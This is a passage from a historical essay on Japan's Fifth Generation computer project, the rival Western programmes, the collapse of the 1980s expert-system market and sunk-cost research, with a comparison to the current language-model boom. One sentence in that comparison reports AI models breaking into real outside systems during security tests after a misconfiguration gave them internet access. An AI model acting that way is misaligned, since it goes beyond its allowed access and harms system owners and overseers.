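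*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) defends the project on the grounds that its aim was government-funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, not commercial results, and that it achieved this aim. The paper adds that research begun under the project continued after the government money stopped, which is unusual.

The historical record supports much of the defence. Furukawa describes the committees as turning away from competitiveness and towards scientific contribution, with the risks that involved. Shapiro later quoted his own 1982 report, which listed Japan's prestige and original research open to all among the project's aims. MITI eventually gave the software away. But Shapiro also wrote in that report that the ultimate goal was to develop systems suited to the major computer applications of the next decade. MITI asked companies for matching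 money, which would be odd if it expected nothing useful for them. And *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language that is sympathetic to the project, says MITI started it to boost the Japanese computer industry.

Even judged as basic research, the project disappointed in one respect. Shapiro said that he and others who believed in the approach had hoped to see its superiority shown beyond doubt within ten years, but ICOT's applications showed only that it was workable. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications once the machines existed, and more on ICOT's researchers having developed the applications in an artificial setting. He thought the people who needed an application should write it. Warren wanted comparisons with the best conventional programs. He argued that running 200 times faster on 256 processors was not enough if a well-written ordinary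 program would have been faster still with similar effort.

### Why the bet lost

The first reason is how quickly ordinary processors improved. Suppose a specialised machine is designed to run logic programs ten times as fast as the ordinary machines available when design begins. If ordinary processors quadruple in speed every three years, as the project's own sequential processors did, they close that gap in five years. A special machine that takes four years to design and build is therefore ahead for only one year. The companies that made ordinary processors could also spread their costs over far more customers.

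By 1992, Warren wrote, advanced ordinary processors ran Prolog as fast as the PSI or faster, and he thought commercial parallel machines might come close to the PIM if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. Bibel accepted that general-purpose machines might be ahead for the time being but expected specialised ones to win eventually. He was half right, since today's AI runs largely on specialised chips, but those chips are designed for the arithmetic of neural networks.

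The second reason is that ICOT changed languages. Prolog finds answers by trying one possibility and going back to try another if it fails. Going back is awkward for processes that run side by side and exchange messages, because a process can't take back a message that another has already acted on. ICOT needed such processes, especially for an operating system, so in the mid-1980s it moved to a new language, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of its own language, KL1. Each KL1 rule has a test, called a guard. As soon as one rule passes, the machine commits to it and permanently drops the alternatives. If Bob had two children, Prolog would find Cara and, if asked, go back for the other. A KL1 version of the family program would find one child and never look for the second, unless the programmer wrote out the search by hand.

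So the project gave up much of what had made logic attractive. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* explains that the name "kernel language" for KL1 indicated the designers' hope of recovering Prolog's powers of search later, but KL1 stayed much the same to the end. Programmers also had to specify which parts of a program should run in parallel, which Warren considered the most important mistake. He thought KL1 was too low-level for most users and too high-level to make the machine run as fast as it could. His own group in Bristol was building a system that found the parallelism automatically, so he had a stake in the argument. Bibel thought KL1 was the best compromise possible at the time.

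The computer scientist Carl Hewitt, who had long promoted a rival approach to parallel programming, is harsher in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009). He argues that compiler technology first developed for Simula, a step-by-step language of the 1960s, far outperformed ICOT's compilers, and that clauses were a poor way to handle concurrent work.

The third reason, which took longest to become clear, was that somebody has to write down every fact and rule in a logic program. That is easy for three generations of a family, but nobody can write down the rules by which people recognise a spoken word, and speech was part of the forecast. The makers of expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, ran into a similar difficulty. Systems that learn from examples avoid the problem, and they now do most of what MITI forecast in 1981. According to a 1992 article in *Nature*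 that Ray cites, neural networks and other kinds of parallel machine already looked more promising by the mid-1980s, but MITI didn't switch because it had told the Ministry of Finance it would build a thousand-processor machine and had to carry on towards that goal.

ICOT's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, describes a more flexible process, in which the researchers planned each stage in detail at the end of the one before and the budget depended on results. Both descriptions can be true, because the project was funded in stages and revised its methods, even its central language, but the researchers didn't end any stage by asking whether logic was the right approach. Bibel considered the unchanged goals one of the project's strengths. Warren thought fixed phases and hardware deliverables suited industrial development but hindered research.

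Switching to neural networks may not have saved the forecast, though, because they needed another quarter of a century, and far more data and computing power, before they handled speech and language well. If MITI had switched in 1986, it would probably have ended the decade with better research but still no thinking computer. Fuchi told the 1992 conference that parallel processing would be at the core of future computing, which came true in the 2000s, when single processors stopped getting much faster. The project was too early on parallel hardware, but with logic it chose the wrong paradigm.

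MITI also let the project end. It extended the final stage from three years to four, partly to keep pursuing the thousand-processor machine, and then paid for a two-year follow-on. That work was mostly rewriting the KL1 software to run on ordinary computers, because hardly anyone could use it otherwise. The follow-on was much less than the evaluators had asked for, and past spending evidently didn't prolong the project much. For the successor, Real World Computing, MITI chose to try several research strategies and appraise them midway before picking any for full development.

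### What other countries spent in response

Japan's 1981 announcement led other countries to spend a good deal of money. Ray mentions a count of about 20 national programmes that followed it. Not all of them were copies, and some sponsors had already wanted to spend the money, but the announcement gave them a justification.

British officials had first approached Japan about cooperating, before the Tokyo conference, but concluded that the Japanese mainly wanted access to British academics' expertise in AI. One of those academics, Donald Michie, reportedly said that working with Japan would be like cooperating with a vacuum cleaner. In April 1983 the government instead announced the Alvey programme of joint research by companies and universities. Its budget was £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public. The stated motive was the growing threat of foreign competition, and the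 minister told the House of Lords that Japan's initiative called for an appropriate response. When a peer asked how much Japan was spending, the minister said he had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey committee's report but felt sure the amount was "fairly substantial", according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament.

The £350 million was worth more than $500 million at the time, so Britain planned to spend more in five years than Japan spent in eleven. However, the Alvey money also covered chips and general software engineering, and companies were to pay £150 million of it.

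Alvey funded about 200 projects. Ray, who worked on its official evaluation, reports that it met its research targets and brought industry and universities closer together. It did not make the industry more competitive. British firms lost market share while it ran, and foreign companies bought all or part of several major ones. In the late 1980s a committee asked for $1.5 billion to extend the work but didn't get it (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). A minister confirmed that Alvey would have no follow-up, only a programme of about £84 million over five years (Hansard, 1988). Brian Oakley, who had directed Alvey, concluded that funding research is not enough to create a high-technology industry.

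The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984. Its first phase had a budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), half from the Community and half from the participants. Treleaven, who advised the European Commission, recalled that government delegates left Tokyo convinced that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computer products. ESPRIT outlasted the other public programmes because the Community absorbed it into its general research funding. Ray reports that participants gained mostly know-how, and critics worried that the results were too far from the market.

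The American computer industry reacted by forming a consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in 1982. Its members paid for it, and it could go ahead only because the government relaxed the laws against collusion between competitors. The *ICL Technical Journal* (1987), published by Britain's main computer maker, counted over 20 member firms and described MCC as far larger than ICOT. The companies grew impatient, and in the late 1980s they had MCC reorganise to produce more results along the way while keeping some long-term research. MCC outlived ICOT and closed in the early 2000s.

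The US government also responded, with a larger programme than Britain's. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, spent over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) states that the purpose was to apply recent advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics to critical defence problems. The agency promised a computerised assistant for pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

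Japan's project mattered to DARPA's Strategic Computing programme mostly as a selling point. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that a 1983 book on the Japanese challenge, by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, was required reading in Congress. But *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, traces it to Robert Kahn of DARPA, who conceived it as a source of patronage for his own professional community and then worked out a political rationale.

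In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who had taken over DARPA's computing office, cut its spending on AI sharply because he doubted the field was ready to produce results. The office moved money to fast parallel computers for scientific calculation. The review *ARPA and SCI* calls the programme's results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. The cuts hit American AI laboratories just as their other source of money, the commercial market for expert systems, was shrinking.

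## Why did the expert-system boom of the 1980s collapse?

Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s made much the same bet as Japan's planners, that people could write down knowledge as rules for a computer to reason from. Managers and investors made this bet separately, without a ministry to coordinate them, and many did so because one program had worked very well at one computer maker.

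### Rules and an engine

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds IF–THEN rules, which programmers usually write after long talks with a specialist. The inference engine is a general program that applies them. Here is a made-up knowledge base for checking computer orders:

```
1. IF the order has a disk drive AND no disk controller
   THEN add a disk controller
2. IF a controller has no slot AND a slot is free
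   THEN put the controller in that slot
3. IF a controller has no slot AND no slot is free
   THEN add an expansion box with four slots
```

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer with no free slots. The engine compares every rule with the order, finds that only rule 1 applies, and adds a controller. On the second pass, the controller has no slot and none is free, so rule 3 applies and the engine adds a box. On the third, rule 2 puts the controller in the box. On the fourth, no rule applies and the engine stops. The facts of the order determined the sequence 1, 3, 2, which the programmer never specified. This method is called forward chaining. Backward chaining, which Prolog used in the family example, starts from a question and looks for facts that would answer it.

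The main attraction was that the rules were separate from the engine. An ordinary payroll program also contains tax rules, but *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that a programmer would have to recode it before it could give tax advice. If the rules are separate, a company can in principle add one without changing the rest of the program. A software firm can also sell the engine without any rules, as a product called a shell.

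### The program everybody pointed to

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose a computer's parts from hundreds of options, so almost every order was different. A typical system had about 90 components. Roughly one order in five lacked a part it needed, and staff had to work out what was missing and where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary software. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University automated it with rules. He called the program R1, and Digital renamed it XCON.

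The prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had 750 rules. The specialists couldn't simply recite what they knew, so he had to show them the program's mistakes. Each conversation about a mistake gave him several new rules. The specialists swore they had told him everything about two parts of the job, but they were wrong.

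In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put it to work in January 1980 and expected it would soon get 90 per cent of orders right. But from May to December, plant staff reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. Around two-fifths of those reports came from bad input or a misunderstanding by the person reporting, which leaves a real fault in roughly a quarter of the orders. The 50 test orders had been far too few to show how much orders could vary.

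The program kept growing. In the table, the figures up to December 1980 are John McDermott's. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, gives those for 1981 and 1984, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing |
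| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | New duties and corrections |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

Digital planned for 12 people to maintain the program in its first year. Five of them worked on the rules, and each took about three months to learn the language. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later trained maintainers through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987 the program had 6,200 rules, and half of them changed each year, or about 60 a week. Soloway and colleagues report that the program still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so Digital was writing a successor in a new language.

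The trouble came partly from how easy it was to add rules to R1. When two rules applied at once, R1's engine chose the more specific one, so a programmer could handle an exception by adding a rule and leaving the old one alone. After enough exceptions, nobody could easily see what the rules did as a whole. This was already evident in the 1980 rewrite, when John McDermott's team eliminated about 150 rules just by removing repetition and finding simpler strategies.

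XCON still saved about nine times what it cost to maintain, if two estimates are roughly right. Polit gives no figure for the savings, but Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put them at $25 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, put the upkeep at $2.7 million a year in 1987. He gave that figure at a reunion of the industry's founders, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

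But other companies shouldn't have expected the same. McDermott had nearly started with another of Digital's product lines, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He believed Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had. Configuration also suited a rule-based program unusually well, because with enough knowledge the program could always pick the right next step and never had to undo one.

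### What companies and investors expected

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could judge the technology by. Around 1982 the popular press took up AI, Japan announced its project, and a number of American corporations decided they wanted expert systems too. They acted on a forecast that programmers would be able to capture the judgement of almost any specialist, and that almost every sizeable company would want them to. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, recalled the idea as being that every company would run several expert systems.

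The people making the forecast often had a stake in it. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis based partly on more than twenty interviews, notes that Feigenbaum co-founded two expert-system firms and co-wrote the 1983 book that alarmed Americans about Japan. He was still optimistic in 1988, when he and two co-authors published a book on how "visionary" companies were making huge profits from computers. In the Los Angeles Times review *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), the reviewer had little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked.

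*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that estimates of commercial investment are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone. IBM, General Motors, General Electric and others built expert systems for their own use. Four start-ups (Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group) sold shells and consulting. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated, Texas Instruments and Xerox sold workstations built to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers programmed in.

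Early sales seemed to confirm the forecast. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that his company was making a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He later called this an illusion because the buyers were all early adopters, many of them research groups with budgets for trying new things, and federal money had distorted the founders' idea of the market. After experimenting, the research groups decided that the tools cost too much or that they could do the work themselves.

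### The warnings of 1984

Some AI researchers were uneasy while the money was still pouring in. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the field's main American conference, held in Austin in 1984, on whether expectations had got out of hand. Drew McDermott of Yale (not John McDermott, who built the R1 expert system) described a worst case five years ahead, in which the big American and Japanese government programmes collapsed, every start-up failed, large companies lost interest and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott didn't think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

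Roger Schank, also of Yale, warned more specifically that the AI groups large companies were setting up would produce less than the companies hoped. There weren't enough trained people to staff them, so many of their members had learned the subject from a book. He predicted that the companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and he advised his colleagues to ask any company starting an AI effort, "When do you expect what?" He also told of a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-system companies and thought that an expert system already contained everything a person knew.

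B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the technical assumption behind the boom, that simple designs could do anything if they had enough rules and ran fast enough.

John McDermott disagreed with the premise, arguing that customers who got less than they hoped for would become better informed and carry on. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but admitted he didn't know how much the ones outside Digital were used or what they saved. His answer should have worried investors more than it did, given that R1 had been in use for over four years.

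The DARPA official expected failures and a shake-out but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. DARPA made cuts three years later. So the panel foresaw fairly well how the collapse would happen, though most of its members thought a collapse improbable.

### Why the market shrank

Cheap general-purpose workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines. Sun and Apollo sold ordinary Unix workstations to far more customers, and these overtook the specialised machines, much as ordinary processors had overtaken Japan's. Even Digital wanted to move away from Lisp. In 1980 R1 needed about 15 minutes of processor time for an average order, and John McDermott expected that rewriting its engine in one of Digital's own languages would cut this to about a minute and a half.

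Hardware doesn't explain why the software firms declined, though. Harmon pointed out that some vendors sold tools for mainframes and others for personal computers, yet the whole market faded at about the same time.

The difficulty of acquiring and updating knowledge explains more of the collapse. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message he should take home about expert systems, and was told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Companies also had to keep updating that knowledge as products, regulations and prices changed. Harmon thought a knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two if nobody maintained it.

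This made shells a poor product. If the engine accounts for a tenth of the cost of a finished system and the rules for the rest, even a perfect, free shell saves the customer only a tenth. (The proportion is invented, but Senator agrees that knowledge was the major cost.) Feigenbaum summed up the firms' error in 2018: "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Customers wanted a working application that would pay for itself within a year. Many also found the tools baffling. Doug Lenat, who advised Inference, loved its shell for its advanced features, but said the first thing customers generally did was turn them off.

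Finished applications could pay very well. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a program that checked the books of General Motors dealers for fraud or mismanagement. While his firm was building it, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The client ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old accounts, and it found the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. But building such programs took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI, which made it a consulting business that could grow only as fast as it could hire.

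Expert systems also failed outside their narrow domains. In the example above, a customer who already owns a disk controller will get a second one, because no rule covers that case and the engine can't detect that anything is odd. Senator lists this brittleness among the main limits of expert systems, along with their lack of common sense and inability to learn. Narrowness hurt sales too. In notes read out at the reunion, Feigenbaum described a trap in which a broad system wasn't powerful enough and a narrow one had too few users. The task a system performed was also often a small part of the job, as with diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's day.

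Several founders still blame management. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp thought that a brilliant chief executive could have saved any of the firms, and both he and Lenat rejected the idea that the market had been too small. Phillips also lists inexperienced management and academic bias among the causes. Poor management certainly did damage, but relational databases are a good test of this explanation. They also came out of research laboratories and went on sale in the same years, yet companies like Oracle grew enormous. Brian McCune, another founder, said that databases replaced systems every company already had. Customers didn't need to interview anyone to know what to put in them.

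### What survived

The firms disappeared or changed business. Inference moved into customer-service software, and none of the big four survives as an independent company. The technique fared much better, as Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees at a mid-1980s tutorial listened until the afternoon coffee break, then said they could put all of this inside their own system.

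Some shell vendors later found a steady market in "business rules", which banks and government agencies use to enforce their own procedures. This knowledge was easy to get because it was already in rulebooks.

The salvage value of an expert system was in its inference engine, which was general enough for other software to absorb. The rules had cost the most, but they were specific to one company and one year. When Syntelligence, which built systems for judging financial risk, was sold, its hard-won experience went with it and never got back to the universities.

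### Does the language-model boom have to end the same way?

Senator compares the 1980s boom with the present one in language models. Both began with real technical progress, attracted a rush of researchers and money, and needed special hardware. The present boom is much larger. He cites corporate AI investment of over $252 billion in 2024, roughly 250 times the 1985 estimate before adjusting for inflation. At the conference that held the 1984 panel, the number of papers with language models in their titles rose from 2 in 2023 to 264 in 2025.

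He proposes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment:** inflated hopes fail, funding dries up and researchers avoid the name, as happened to expert systems.
- **Realism:** the bubble deflates slowly, people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes a component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

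Senator hopes for a slow deflation but acknowledges that language models could lead to an explosion. He wrote this in 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, and the evidence has changed a lot since then.

Most of the causes of the expert-system collapse don't apply to today's AI. Language models learn from text, which removes the bottleneck of the 1980s, although Senator notes that what they learn can be wrong and is hard to inspect. They also aren't limited to narrow tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In 1984, by contrast, the best-known expert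 system arranged parts in cabinets, and its developer had trouble vouching for another expert system outside Digital. Specialised chips are also a safer business than Lisp machines were, because some of the world's richest companies make them in huge numbers.

The closest parallel with generative AI is the difficulty of getting the technology to work inside a customer's business. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing in 2025. Vendors who tried to sell expert-system shells to corporate computing departments had similar trouble. The MIT figure predates the systems of 2026, so it is weak evidence about them.

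Investors can also lose a great deal of money on a technology that works. Chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), which resembles a bust. Internet shares also crashed in 2000, and the internet still transformed the world, so Senator's first and third endings can both happen to the same technology. The market for expert systems shrank because they were too expensive to fill with knowledge and keep up to date. A fall in share prices isn't evidence that language models have that problem.

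In addition to his three endings, Senator warns that companies racing each other could deploy AI without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, which would bring heavy regulation and a collapse in funding. This looks more plausible now than when he wrote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

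## Did these programmes continue because of the money already spent?

People usually blame the sunk-cost effect when a sponsor keeps paying for something that isn't working. Whether it explains the nuclear aeroplane, the Fifth Generation project and the expert-system boom depends on how strongly it influences people who make such decisions, and on what else could have kept the money coming.

### What the experiments found

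The best-known field evidence comes from theatre tickets. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay full price or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the next six months, buyers who had paid more went to more plays, although nobody could get the money back. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that a discount may suggest that the plays aren't very good, which would also reduce attendance.

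Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine decisions. In one scenario, the president of an airline company has spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90 per cent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that is faster and cheaper to run, and the president must decide whether to spend the last 10 per cent. This is closer to a research funder's position than the theatre tickets are, because the president is deciding whether to spend more, while a ticket holder only decides whether to use something already bought.

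Pooling about 100 samples from psychology experiments of both kinds from 1976 to 2013 gives an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations for using things already bought and 0.44 for continuing projects, a gap that could be chance. An effect of 0.44 means that a person who has spent a lot will be more committed than one who has spent little about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if past spending had no effect. In the project experiments, the effect was larger when a long time passed between the first investment and the next, which suggests that long programmes may be more susceptible. Training in economics made no detectable difference. But most participants answered hypothetical questions, many were students, and hardly any of the project experiments used experienced decision-makers.

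The results also differ between experiments far more than chance would explain. One reason may be that in many scenarios, like the airline's, spending and completion rise together. Someone who agrees to finish a plane that is 90 per cent built may be influenced by the $10 million already spent or by how little is left to do. When experimenters varied the two separately, several found that only nearness to completion mattered, though at least one found that both did.

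It is well established that people say they would honour sunk costs, but the effect is much less reliable when they have real money at stake. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral's *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2022) found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios, but in its paid experiment people who had invested more at first were less likely to continue. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues charged 1,806 people $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, at random, to play a counting game for pay. The players knew the possible prices before buying a ticket, so they couldn't take a high price as a sign of quality. Paying $2 more made them play about 1.1 minutes longer in a game that lasted 14 minutes on average, an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations. Earlier field experiments with water purifiers in Zambia and with mosquito nets found no effect of price on use.

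Past effort may keep people committed to a project more than past spending does. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues had participants do sums to advance imaginary projects. People were more willing to take on a hard second sum if the first had been hard. Part of this difference may be a selection effect, because participants reached the second sum only if they had agreed to do the first, and someone who accepts a hard sum is probably keener at that moment than someone who accepts an easy one.

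Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, the starting point for most research on escalation of commitment, tested whether people invest more to justify their own decisions, rather than because of the money already spent. He asked 240 students to act for a company that had put $10 million into one of its two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others learned that another officer had chosen it. Staw told some students that the division had since done well and others that it had done badly, then asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and then got bad news gave it the most. The initial investment was $10 million in every case, so the experiment can't show whether a larger sunk cost produces more commitment.

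Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 400 people. People again gave more to a division they had chosen, by 0.41 standard deviations. But they gave it more when it had done well ($11.5 million) than when it had done badly ($8.4 million, less than half of the money). Białek and colleagues, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), had already tried with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants put more into the more promising projects.

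People may not have a general weakness for sunk costs. For *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), psychologists at the University of Wrocław gave 395 people sunk-cost scenarios, most of them standard ones. If the scenarios measured one trait, somebody who fell for one would tend to fall for the others. The consistency of the answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable. Answers were most consistent across four questions about radar-proof planes, but in two of those the company hadn't yet spent anything on the plane, so the consistency probably came from people's opinions about building planes.

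The strongest evidence about managers comes from company takeovers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a firm agrees to hand over a million shares worth $100 each, and its share price rises by 8.5 per cent with the stock market before the deal closes. The firm now pays $108.5 million for a business it had agreed to buy for $100 million. The extra cost is due to luck and is unrelated to whether the purchase was a good idea.

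*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) used such deals to compare lucky and unlucky American firms. When a market movement of about that size raised the cost of a deal, the rate at which firms later sold the business fell by 8 to 9 per cent. A rising market might also make the business itself worth keeping, so Guenzel checked whether market movements predicted later sales when deals were priced in dollars, where the market can't change the cost, or when the movements came after the deals had closed. They did not in either case. The effect shrank by 30 to 50 per cent once the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was weaker in firms that were short of money. Among experienced managers, then, the sunk-cost effect is real but modest, and partly tied to the person who made the original decision.

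### Good reasons to keep going

Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research on escalation in 2012 and sorted its causes into features of the project, psychological causes, social causes and the structure of the organisation. Some of these causes are also good reasons to continue. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that people are often right to let past spending influence them, because it gives them information, affects their reputation, or limits the money and time they have left.

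The information can favour either stopping or continuing. Suppose a prize worth 300 lies behind one of ten doors, and each door costs 100 to open. Finding the prize takes an average of 5.5 doors, or 550, so the search isn't worth starting. But if somebody has already opened seven doors and found nothing, the average cost of finding the prize behind the remaining three is 200. That person is right to continue, even though an observer would see someone who has wasted 700 on a foolish search and refuses to stop.

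Now suppose there is an even chance that a project is impossible, and that if it is possible, it has a one-in-three chance of succeeding each year. The chance of success in the first year is 17 per cent. After three failed years it is about 8 per cent. Each failure makes it more likely that the project is impossible, so here past spending that has produced only failures is a reason to stop. After a long series of failures, a sponsor has to judge whether the remaining possibilities are running out, as with the doors, or whether there may be nothing to find.

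A sponsor may also continue because quitting is expensive, or because the budget is gone and there isn't enough left to start anything else.

Reputation gives people a further reason to continue. In a set of experiments with 3,888 people, observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to decision-makers who had escalated their commitment than to those who had stopped. This trust was justified, since those who had escalated later returned 15 per cent more. Mattei (2025), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found that people persist mainly to protect their reputations and relationships, and that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed. A politician who keeps a bad project going may therefore be serving his own interests, even though taxpayers lose.

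The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that a person can reasonably want past sacrifices not to have been in vain, and that what people do later can affect whether they were. If someone dies halfway through a worthwhile piece of work, a friend may finish it partly so that the effort wasn't wasted. This is a fair point about how people value their own lives and one another's, but it gives little reason to continue a public programme. Most of what a government has spent is other people's money, and finishing something nobody needs doesn't make that spending worthwhile.

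### Concorde and Shoreham

In Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*, Guenzel gives Concorde as an example of the sunk-cost effect. The article dates the investment to between 1976 and 2003, but those are the years when the airliner carried passengers, and the governments had spent most of the development money before then. A better test is the decision Britain faced in 1964, when a new government tried to withdraw after spending only a small part of the eventual cost. The 1962 treaty with France had no withdrawal clause, France refused to let Britain leave, and British ministers feared having to pay damages if the French took them to the International Court of Justice. Britain stayed because leaving looked expensive, not because it had already spent so much. Past spending may have had more influence later, when the total was larger, but by then there was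 also less left to pay.

It is harder to tell whether past spending kept the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island going. In the 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company expected to build it for about $75 million, but the cost passed $5 billion. The company finished the plant but never ran it commercially, largely because local and state officials refused to take part in plans for evacuating the area after an accident.

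Jerry Ross and Staw, who wrote the main case study of Shoreham, found psychological and social causes of the escalation, which probably included a sunk-cost effect. But the company had also spent so much on the plant that a write-off could have bankrupted it. The construction money was sunk, but bankruptcy was a future cost of stopping, so a manager following the forward-looking rule should count it. The company gave the plant up in 1989, after spending more than ever, under a settlement that made quitting affordable by letting it charge more for electricity.

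### What the record should show

The nuclear aeroplane programme partly fits the label of a sunk-cost effect, but the Fifth Generation project and the expert-system boom don't. Each possible explanation for why a programme continued should leave different evidence in the record.

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Sunk-cost effect | Support grows with the amount spent even when prospects don't improve, and weakens when the people who chose the project leave |
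| Nearness to completion | Estimates of the remaining cost keep falling |
| Shifting military needs | Sponsors change or drop the project when the need changes or disappears |
| Rivalry | Support jumps on news of a competitor |
| Contractors' interests | The people paid to do the work supply the hopeful estimates |
| Fixed schedule | Money flows until the planned date, whatever the results, and then stops |

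**The nuclear aeroplane.** Support for the aeroplane didn't grow as spending rose. The Air Force revived the programme at the end of 1953, when the government had spent far less than it later did, and Kennedy ended it when total spending was at its highest. York listed the programme's cost while arguing against it. In 1953, unspent money from earlier years kept the contractors going and saved the programme.

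Nearness to completion doesn't explain much either. Both the Lexington group in 1948 and Kennedy in 1961 estimated the remaining cost of a first flight at $1 billion or more, so 13 years of work had hardly reduced it. Finishing looked sensible only under the supporters' much lower estimate.

Newcomers made the most serious attempts to stop the aeroplane, a pattern that resembles a sunk-cost effect. Eisenhower's administration was about three months old when the National Security Council decided to eliminate the programme, and Kennedy had been president for less than ten weeks when he cancelled it. York had held his post for only a few months when he ended the plans for flight. This is consistent with Guenzel's finding about departing chief executives. But newcomers also bring different beliefs and owe fewer favours, and Eisenhower's own administration restored the programme to high priority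 within eight months. The evidence of a personal attachment to past spending is suggestive at best.

The other explanations fit better than sunk costs. Rivalry fits the period after Sputnik, when fear of a Soviet nuclear bomber helped keep the money coming. Military need fits the programme's end, because York stopped the plans for flight a month after the Joint Chiefs said they could no longer establish a requirement. It doesn't fit 1953, when the National Security Council saw no need and the work continued anyway. The contractors' interests fit throughout. General Electric's engineers supplied hopeful forecasts, and a sponsor who believed them had a reason to continue even without a sunk-cost effect.

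The engine test building in Idaho looks like a purer example of continuing because of money already spent, since the builders had several months of work left when the AEC's commissioners voted against flights from the site. Someone may have been reluctant to leave the building unfinished. But the AEC was slow to pass on the news of the vote, so it is at least as likely that nobody with the power to stop the work connected the vote to the construction.

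The aeroplane is therefore a clear case of escalation of commitment. The sunk-cost effect probably influenced some of its champions but wasn't the main cause. Letters or minutes in which officials argued that they had spent too much to stop would strengthen the evidence for a sunk-cost effect, especially if the same officials thought the prospects poor. Arguments that a flight was close wouldn't, because anyone who believed that had a reason to continue regardless of past spending.

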